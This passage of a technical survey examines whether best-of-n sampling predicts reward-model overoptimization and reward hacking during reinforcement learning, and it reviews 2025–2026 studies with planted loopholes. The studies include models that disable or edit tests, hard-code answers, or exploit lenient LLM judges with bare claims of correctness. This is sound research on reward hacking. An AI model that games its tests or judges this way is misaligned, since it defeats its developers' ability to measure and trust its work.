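| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 52.8% | 30.2% |
| InternLM2 7B | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| ArmoRM | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Eurus | 35.6% | 29.2% |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B | 26.2% | 26.0% |

Across all ten reward models, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.85 for the Mistral policy and about the same for the Llama policy. As in *RewardBench 2*, much of it comes from the extremes. Without the two best and two worst selectors, the correlation for the Mistral policy drops to about 0.57. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM beat InternLM2 by 10 percentage points in best-of-64, but training with either one produced equally accurate policies.

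The PPO results are also too close together to rank reliably. They span 4.2 percentage points, compared with 30 for best-of-64, and each accuracy, measured on 500 problems, has a standard error of about 2 points. Best-of-n makes the differences between reward models much easier to see, but some of those differences may have little effect on training.

Some reward models that selected well were not practical for training. The two that did best with the Llama policy in best-of-64, at 55.0% and 52.8%, were process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. To use them reliably, a program has to split the solution into steps. Llama's output was hard to control in this respect, so Kim and colleagues did not run PPO with them.

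They also asked whether overoptimization in best-of-n predicts how well PPO will work. For each reward model, they drew 1,024 answers per problem and plotted the proxy reward and the accuracy of the selected answers against n. They measured overoptimization as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. This measure accounts for more than 70% of the variation in PPO accuracy. Best-of-64 accuracy accounts for about 72% and requires one-sixteenth as many samples.

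Kim and colleagues call their measure the degree of overoptimization, but it reflects any gap between the curves, so it can be large even if accuracy never falls. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model tends to train a somewhat better policy if it tracks correctness well in best-of-n, but not that the point where best-of-n starts to decline predicts the point where PPO does.

The best way to test a reward model also differed between the methods. Kim and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a reward model on a set of correct and incorrect answers. The strict score gives credit only if the correct answer outscores every incorrect one, while the lenient score gives partial credit for each incorrect answer that the correct one outscores. If a correct answer outscores eight of nine incorrect ones, the strict score is zero and the lenient score is 89%.

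The strict score correlated strongly with best-of-n results but more weakly with PPO results. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because best-of-n depends on precise ranking, while PPO needs a stable learning signal.

### Which answers a reward model has to rank correctly

Scoring a reward model on a benchmark takes even less compute than testing it with best-of-n, because it needs no new samples from the base model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well benchmark scores predict results for best-of-n and for training. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different share of its preference labels reversed. Each model served as the gold reward with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the gold reward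 directly.

Accuracy on the RewardBench answers had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n and 0.61 with those of PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different results under either method. Wen and colleagues had expected accuracy to predict best-of-n better, since best-of-n stays closer to the base model and is more stable. But when the test answers came only from the model to be optimized, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO.

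The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues sorted the answers to each prompt by gold reward and tested the reward models on pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO contained one of the best answers and a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward answers with higher gold rewards, so the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones.

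This suggests a better test for a reward model intended for training. If the base model rarely writes very good answers, an ordinary best-of-n experiment contains few of them unless n is large. The developer could add some to the test from a stronger model or an earlier training run.

The choice of prompts also mattered more for PPO. A reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with best-of-n results on those prompts, but only at about 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts may affect one another during PPO, because one update changes the model's behavior on all of them. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, so a developer can test a reward model on mathematics without affecting how the policy handles conversation.

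Even for best-of-n, accuracy is not enough to predict overoptimization. If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine what fraction of each gain in proxy reward was real (half, at 75% accuracy). In the experiments, some pairs of proxy and gold reward models did not fit this relationship. With one gold reward model, optimizing against any of the proxies caused almost no decline in gold reward, while with another, nearly every proxy led to a noticeable decline.

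Some training methods require less of the reward model than PPO does. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment in which nine reward models each picked preferred answers from the same pool of 128,000, which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had written for 8,000 prompts. The researchers then trained Llama with DPO on each set of choices, and 12,190 human votes determined the final scores. Because the reward model never has to score an answer from the trained policy, skill at ranking the base model's answers should carry over more directly than with PPO. The policy can still learn and exaggerate any flaw that the choices favor.

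### Ensembles under both methods

Developers also use best-of-n to test remedies for overoptimization. A common one is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In two 2023 studies that tried ensembles with both best-of-n and PPO, the ensembles prevented overoptimization less completely in PPO training than in best-of-n.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. It combined their scores conservatively, either by taking the lowest or by taking the average and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, neither method led to overoptimization up to n = 12,500, even when 25% of the training comparisons were mislabelled. Taking a plain average did lead to overoptimization with the mislabelled data.

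In PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse. The best-of-n experiment correctly showed that conservative ensembles help, but a developer who relied on it would have thought the ensembles needed no KL penalty.

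In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preference data to compare two kinds of ensemble. In one, the five reward models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In the other, each model had its own pretraining run, which made the ensemble more diverse but took much more compute. They scored the results with a larger reward model.

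On a summarization task with best-of-64, the more diverse ensemble's choices beat the base model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other ensemble and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. The remedies ranked in the same order in reinforcement learning, where the more diverse ensemble also did best. But reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the base model, and in some runs the judge's score fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with the more diverse ensembles.

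The amount of reward hacking detected depended on the judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. A second judge, a PaLM 2 model not trained on this data, detected more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for output features that training had exaggerated. About 8% of the answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant were in list format, but after training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When training rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble did not prevent any of this because all its members gave higher scores to the same features.

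Best-of-n might have given some warning of the lists. If the base model wrote lists as often as they appeared in the preference data, 93% of prompts would have at least one list among 32 answers, and a reward model that favored lists would often select it. But a developer would have to check the selected answers for changes in format to notice this, because neither an improving average score nor disagreement within the ensemble would reveal the problem.

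Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so it cannot test a remedy that depends on the policy changing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes a reward model that adapts during training by using the policy's hidden states, which are the network's internal activations as it processes an answer. In an example with 16 answers, the hidden states of overoptimized answers differed clearly from those of normal ones. A best-of-n experiment cannot show whether this reward model would adapt fast enough as a policy learns to exploit it.

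## Training runs with planted loopholes

Researchers can test whether sampling predicts reward hacking by planting a loophole, counting how often the untrained model hits it, and then training the model. Several groups did so in 2026. The count helped predict hacking, but with the same count, hacking can begin at very different points in training depending on the training settings.

### A hidden reward for one word

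Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) used a very simple loophole. The company, which offers hosted reinforcement learning, asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded any story that contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. It tested six words, each in a separate training run of up to 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

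| Rewarded word | Share of base-model stories with the word | Training steps until half the stories have it | n at which half of best-of-n winners would have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 1 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 9 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 44 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | about 150 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | about 220 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | about 430 |

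The last column comes from the formula 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, with the word as the only reward and p as its base rate.

Ranking the words by base rate gave the correct order for all six. However, rarity increased the n required for selection more than it increased the number of training steps. From "forgotten" to "Tuesday", the required n rises about fiftyfold, while the number of training steps rises about ninefold.

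For the two moderately common words, "forgotten" and "midnight", the odds of the word appearing grew by about 25% per step on average, as they would if each step raised the α of a tilted policy by the same amount. At this pace "ocean" and "copper" would have taken about 25 steps and "Tuesday" 28, but all three took far longer. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase. At first, only about one in five batches of 128 stories contains "Tuesday", and training on a batch without the word does not reinforce it.

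The three lowest base rates are uncertain because they match just one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. A single occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%, so the order of the three rarest words could be partly due to chance.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity makes a hack safe. Even "Tuesday" appeared about once in 600 stories, often enough that a best-of-1,000 experiment would find it about 80% of the time. A one-in-a-million exploit would probably not have appeared in any of the 100 batches.

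Rewarding a rare word also changed the rest of the story. When the rewarded word was "Tuesday", nine other tracked words changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20. Rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, had almost no such effect. Best-of-n might show the same shift, since the few base-model stories that mention a day of the week may already be a different kind of story. Checking this would take a few thousand samples and no training.

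### The same loophole with easier and harder tasks

In a second set of runs by Prime Intellect, the prompts asked for short texts that met several conditions, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward combined a visible score for meeting the conditions with a hidden bonus for the word "silver", which was the loophole. Only the calculation of the visible score changed between runs.

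| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers had the word |
|---|---|---|
| Every check must pass | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

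The untrained model's base rate for "silver" was the same in every row, yet the slowest onset came twice as late as the fastest. If the task is impossible or trivial, all the answers get the same visible score, and they differ only in whether they earn reward for the hidden word. If the visible score varies and can still improve, it also affects each update, so the word has less influence. The post gives one onset per condition, so small differences, such as 47 against 51 steps, may be due to chance.

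The researchers also added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. This sped up the hacking. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the rule made it harder to improve at the visible task, and the hidden bonus became the easier way to gain reward.

Best-of-n on the combined reward would show part of this effect. When every answer fails the visible task, an answer with "silver" always wins, but under the averaged scores it may lose to a better answer without the word. However, best-of-n uses only the untrained model's visible scores, so it cannot show how competition from the task weakens as the policy improves and has less left to gain.

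### Simulating the onset of hacking

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied the effect of training settings on a much larger scale, using 325 GRPO runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In most runs, the loophole let a model supply its own tests. In the others, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. The runs covered 33 recipes, or combinations of starting model, prompt order, samples per prompt, learning rate and other settings, and produced over 19.3 million samples. They defined the onset of hacking as the point at which half the samples exploited the loophole.

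A higher initial hacking rate did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Some policies that hacked more often before training took substantially longer to reach the halfway point than policies that had hardly hacked. The training recipe also changed the onset considerably when the starting policy was held fixed. Drawing more samples per prompt could make the onset earlier, probably because rare hacks then turned up sooner. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. This explanation would fit Prime Intellect's results for tasks that were too difficult.

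They then built a simulator that predicts the onset without running the training in question. It works as follows:

1. For each training prompt, estimate from samples of the untrained model how often its answers are correct, hacks or neither. For the main loophole this took 1,024 samples on each of 992 problems, about a million in all.
2. Select the prompts that the recipe would use at the next step, and draw the planned number of outcomes for each from these probabilities.
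3. Compare the reward for each outcome with the average for its prompt and divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to change the probabilities for every prompt. Two learned effects drive the change: one strengthens or weakens shifts that training has already caused, and the other adds new ones. A hack on one prompt can therefore make hacks more likely on others.
5. Repeat until the end of the run and record when hacks first make up half the outcomes. Simulate the whole run 100 times to get a range of onsets.

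The learned effects in step 4 come from real training runs. In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the real medians was 0.85. For comparison, when they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others, the error was 23.5% and the rank correlation was 0.67. Runs of the same recipe evidently have quite different onsets, which limits how precisely any method can predict a single run.

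The recipe with the lower learning rate probably makes the average errors look too low. Its error was exactly zero for both the simulator and the real runs, likely because hacking never reached half the samples, in which case the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the simulator's average error is still lower, at 12.9% compared with 26.9% for the real runs.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to help design and select four prompt orders. In real training, these orders delayed hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems legitimately before hacking began.

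A best-of-n experiment samples from the untrained model, so it could provide the simulator's starting probabilities but not the rules for how they change. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for an average run of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute if a developer has many recipes to compare. The reference runs must also come from the same training environment as the target, so a developer with a new set of problems would need new reference runs.

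Frequency can also be a misleading guide to which behavior training will favor. With the loophole based on visible examples, many of the programs that passed only the examples were honest but incorrect attempts. Programs with hard-coded answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate training.

### Why the base rate predicts onset in one study and not in the other

Prime Intellect compared words whose base rates differed by a factor of about 500, with the prompt and training settings fixed, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes. Their results are consistent if the base rate determines how often a hack appears during training, while other factors determine whether the hack is rewarded and how much that reward changes the policy.

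Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured some of these factors separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge of whether each answer matched the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. For 14 patterns of this kind, the researchers calculated

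exposure = samples per step × share of samples with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

This is the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start of training. The patterns appeared only 19 times in 174,760 answers from the original model, which was too rare to study, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on data that included them at known rates.

In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit a pattern. In all 12, the pattern it learned to exploit first was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only two.

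In six further runs, the patterns that the policy wrote more often were the ones the judge accepted less often. In one run, the policy wrote a false appeal to authority in 2.1% of answers and the judge accepted 61% of them, which gives an exposure of 3.3 at 256 samples per step. The policy made unsupported claims of proof in only 0.6% of answers and the judge accepted 90% of them, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the appeal to authority first. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first and a range of steps in which the exploitation would begin, although the ranges were wide.

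A best-of-n experiment would probably have led to the same prediction about which pattern came first. The judge only accepts or rejects, so many answers tie for the highest score. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it returns each pattern roughly in proportion to how often the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. In the example above, with a large enough n, about 6% of the selected answers would be appeals to authority and 2.5% would be claims of proof. A developer would see that appeals to authority were more common, but might not expect a pattern found in 6% of selected answers to dominate the policy's output after training.

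The onset was nearly inversely proportional to exposure. The fitted formula gives about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 68 steps at 4. The formula does not carry over to other training set-ups. In Prime Intellect's experiment, "copper" had an exposure of about 0.4 if each batch contained 128 stories. The formula would put its onset after step 700, but half the stories contained the word by step 45. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times as high, which may explain much of the difference.

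Problem difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems, even at exposures as high as 9.4. GRPO gives a rewarded answer more weight when fewer answers in its group earn a reward. For groups of eight, the weight is √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. On hard problems, q was about 20% early in training, which gives a weight of 1.9. On easy problems, it was about 65%, which gives 0.7. The same hack therefore received almost three times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones.

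Exposure at the start of training is a poor predictor of what happens after the first takeover. In six runs, a second pattern later reached the exploitation threshold, and it always had a higher acceptance rate than the first. Once nearly every answer is a hack that the judge usually accepts, another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. These later patterns would not have ranked first in samples from the untrained model.

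### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

A developer also has to sample the right model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a small change before reinforcement learning can matter. The models solved arithmetic puzzles by editing two files, one with the puzzle and one with the test. A model could pass by finding a correct expression or by tampering with either file.

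Only two of eight models learned to hack when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, of which about 1.2% were hacks. The models still rarely hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but several that had not learned to hack before now did so during training. By the end, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hacked on more than 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the hacks from its fine-tuning data, its hacking rate stayed near zero.

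The hacks entered the data because the researchers selected solutions in the common way, keeping every one that passed the test. This removes failed attempts but keeps successful cheating. Best-of-n with the same test would have the same problem, so a developer who uses it to prepare training data can introduce hacks that reinforcement learning later amplifies.

In a separate test, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In three small models, hacking began latest with the 5% mixture. In one model, all three mixtures eventually led to hacking on about 80% of problems. In the other two, the 5% mixture also led to a lower final hacking rate.

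These results support the claim that the base rate affects whether a model learns to hack, but not that it is a complete explanation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the same fine-tuning as the Qwen model and also started with a hacking rate near zero, but it never learned to hack. A larger sample before training might have shown that the two models' base rates differed, since "near zero" could mean one answer in a thousand or one in a million.

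Sampling the models before fine-tuning would have missed the hacks that fine-tuning introduced, and perhaps also the form they took. The fine-tuned Qwen model almost always disabled the test, while a smaller Qwen model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

### Discovering a flaw and exploiting it

Some reward hacks start late and spread within a few dozen steps, while others start earlier and spread slowly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment called CHERRL for studying onset and spread separately. A language-model judge scored answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and a second judge added a bonus for one irrelevant habit. The score without the bonus served as the gold reward.

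They tested four habits on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio with success | Hacking onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
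| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the habit is in successful and unsuccessful answers. For example, if 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.54. Wang and colleagues measured it over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. They argue that a habit is easier to discover when it is more common in successful answers, because training then reinforces both the habit and success. When the habit is more common in failed answers, learning to succeed discourages it.

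A developer could calculate the same ratio from a pool of best-of-n samples with almost no extra work, but the evidence that the ratio is useful is limited. The researchers repeated two of the settings, the fixed format on instructions and the particular words on health questions, with smaller and larger bonuses. In both cases the fixed format had the higher ratio but the later onset, the opposite of the general pattern. The two settings use different datasets, so the ratio may be more useful for comparing habits on the same task.

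Neither judge rewarded an exploit that the policy never produced. Wang and colleagues say that in the two settings without hacking, the habit was probably too rare for training to discover in the time available. An odds ratio does not measure how often the habit occurs, so a count is still needed.

How quickly the policy exploited a loophole seemed to depend on how hard the habit was to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each habit directly, it succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% of the time for the fixed format. The format was also the only habit that spread slowly after its onset. Its share of high-scoring answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. Only one setting showed this slow growth, but asking for a habit directly is an easy test to run. It also provides information that ordinary sampling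 doesn't, because a model that rarely shows a habit may still find it easy to produce once it has a reason to.

### Estimating exploits that are too rare to count

All these predictions depend on seeing the exploit in samples. If an exploit occurs once in 100 million answers, estimating its rate by counting is impractical, and best-of-n will hardly ever return it, because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times more likely. Importance sampling can in principle estimate such a rate from far fewer samples, by making the exploit more common and then correcting for the change.

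Suppose a model writes a certain opening once in a million answers, and exploits a flaw half the time after writing it. A researcher uses a second model that writes the opening in 10% of cases, and lets the original model finish each answer. Among 1,000 answers, about 100 will have the opening and 50 will contain the exploit. The original model writes the opening one hundred-thousandth as often as the second model, so each exploit counts as 0.00001. The estimated exploit rate for the original model is 50 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in 2 million, which matches the true rate.

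The method fails if the second model rarely writes the openings that usually lead the original model to the exploit. Those cases would carry very large weights, but a limited sample is unlikely to include any, so the estimate will usually be too low.

This happened in a 2026 experiment by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of some exploits in programming tasks and tested whether it learned other kinds. To obtain suitable openings, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning and then had the copy write out its reasoning. The original model continued from the first few words. They compared the estimates with direct counts, using 64 samples per problem at the earlier checkpoints:

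| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Up to checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They became roughly accurate only when ordinary sampling could easily find the exploits. The impossible figure of 140% results from noisy weights.

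The model's early exploits help explain the failure. At checkpoint 15, about 62% of them involved no reasoning about cheating and seemed to be accidents of careless code. The borrowed openings encouraged deliberate exploits, so they missed these accidental ones, which were the most common kind at that point. By checkpoint 44, only 17% of exploits lacked reasoning about cheating.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each kind of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. With checkpoints up to about step 14, the slopes perfectly separated the six cases in which the rate exceeded 10% from the ten in which it did not.

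But the test used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, rather than reinforcement learning. The prediction was also easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the task was mostly to identify which model was learning to exploit. Measuring a trend also requires several checkpoints, so it can't be done with the untrained model alone.

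*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also found an early signal in checkpoints. It probed models directly for three components of a proposed learned precursor to hacking. The resulting score rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did, and it helped predict later hacking even among checkpoints that hacked very little at the time. A developer could use such a score to stop a run early, but would need checkpoints from that run to compute it.

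Rare behavior can also be concentrated in a few prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to produce the behavior. For each prompt in the small set, they estimated the probability p that the model's answer shows the behavior. Among the most dangerous prompts, −log(−log p) tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to larger sets.

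For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 30,000, and the worst in 100,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

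In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method might help a developer estimate whether some prompt in a large training set is likely to reveal, early in training, an exploit that a best-of-n test on a few hundred prompts could miss. It assumes that the model stays fixed and that the small and large prompt sets come from the same distribution. Reinforcement learning breaks the first assumption as soon as it updates the model, so the forecast can describe only the start of a run.

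## Whether training produces behaviour that sampling the base model would miss

In Prime Intellect's experiments, a few thousand samples from the untrained model would very probably have contained every word that training later spread. Reinforcement learning can find exploits that best-of-n would miss only if it learns to produce outputs that the base model almost never produces, for example by assembling an exploit from partial successes. Most research on whether this happens is about correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, with an automatic check as the reward. This research also bears on reward hacking, because the training algorithm treats a correct solution that the base model almost never writes the same way as an equally rare exploit.

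### Pass@k and the case for reweighting

Researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is correct, to compare models before and after training. If each sample has probability p of solving a problem, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, and a benchmark score averages this over all problems. When the reward reliably identifies correct answers, pass@k is also the accuracy of best-of-k, because best-of-k then returns a correct answer whenever it draws one.

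An invented benchmark with two problems shows how training can help at small k and hurt at large k:

| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 100% | 0.01% | 50% | 51% |

Training has only moved probability among answers the base model already gave, making a common success certain and nearly eliminating a rare one. If training had taught the model to solve problems the base model could not, the trained model would still solve more problems than the base model when both are given many samples per problem (large k).

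Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models usually overtake their trained versions when both are given enough attempts at each problem. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and passed them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Programming and visual reasoning tasks gave similar results.

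Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the trained model solved almost no problem that the base model could not. For two of these problems, they also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which reflects how well the base model predicts each token on average. The perplexity was low, as it is for answers the base model tends to write. But this test could easily miss something new. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, even if the whole solution depends on that token.

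The limit does not seem to come from the size of the network. A model of the same size trained on a stronger model's written solutions had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k.

### Prolonged training and the "invisible leash"

Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for a long time with a version of GRPO designed to keep its answers varied. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), they reported lasting expansion of the model's abilities on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, but plateaus on others.

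*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, examined the ProRL models question by question. The team drew up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question and up to 16,384 for some puzzles. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved at least once. Both models solved another 2,388. Every other model in the main comparison also lost more questions in total than it gained.

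These totals combine tasks with very different results. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. Both sides can therefore be right, because prolonged training made some new problems solvable while the total number of solvable problems fell.

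For reward hacking, the 48 new solutions matter more than the net loss, because an exploit among them would concern a developer even though 175 other solutions were lost. However, a question that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a 44% chance of showing no success in 8,192. Some of the 48 may therefore be solutions that the base model can already produce, but too rarely for an ordinary best-of-n experiment to find.

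### What the 2026 studies changed

Many of the published crossings are statistically weak. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compared nine publicly available trained models, including four from Yue et al. (2025), with their base models on 1,000 problems. Only one trained model showed both a clear lead at small k and a clear deficit at large k, and that result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The tests often had too little statistical power to detect a small deficit, so they do not show that the crossings were false.

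The limit on answer length also affected the results. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit on 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for the trained model. The base model never overtook the trained one at this limit, but it clearly did at 32,000 tokens.

With the longer limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, and two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. One of the smaller models, ProRL, led its base model by 11.4 percentage points on a single attempt but trailed it by 2.1 points at k = 128. Yang also trained four models with GRPO under controlled conditions. All four fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096.

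Yang traced the losses to a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Many hard problems became easier, but on 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

Exact reweighting by reward would not produce this crossing. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of success on every problem by exp(α). A factor of 37 raises the success rate on the first AIME problem from 11% to 82%, and the odds on the second should have increased by the same factor. The tilted policy would be ahead of the base model at every k. A crossing is therefore evidence both that training stayed within the base model's support and that it departed from the optimum of KL-regularized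 reinforcement learning. It also means best-of-n can reveal rare behaviors that training then eliminates.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that during ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter model, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. The total number of solvable problems still fell, because more problems stopped being solvable. The losses built up late in training. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

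Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's. With no correct answers to reinforce, these updates can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which shifts probability to other answers. In principle, training could make a rare exploit likely enough to be sampled in the same way, even if no earlier sample had contained it.

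Standard GRPO does not learn from a problem when all the sampled answers earn the same reward. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to solve this with worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability before continuing with GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Because the new solutions came partly from the teacher, the result does not show reinforcement learning discovering them unaided.

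### What pass@k cannot show

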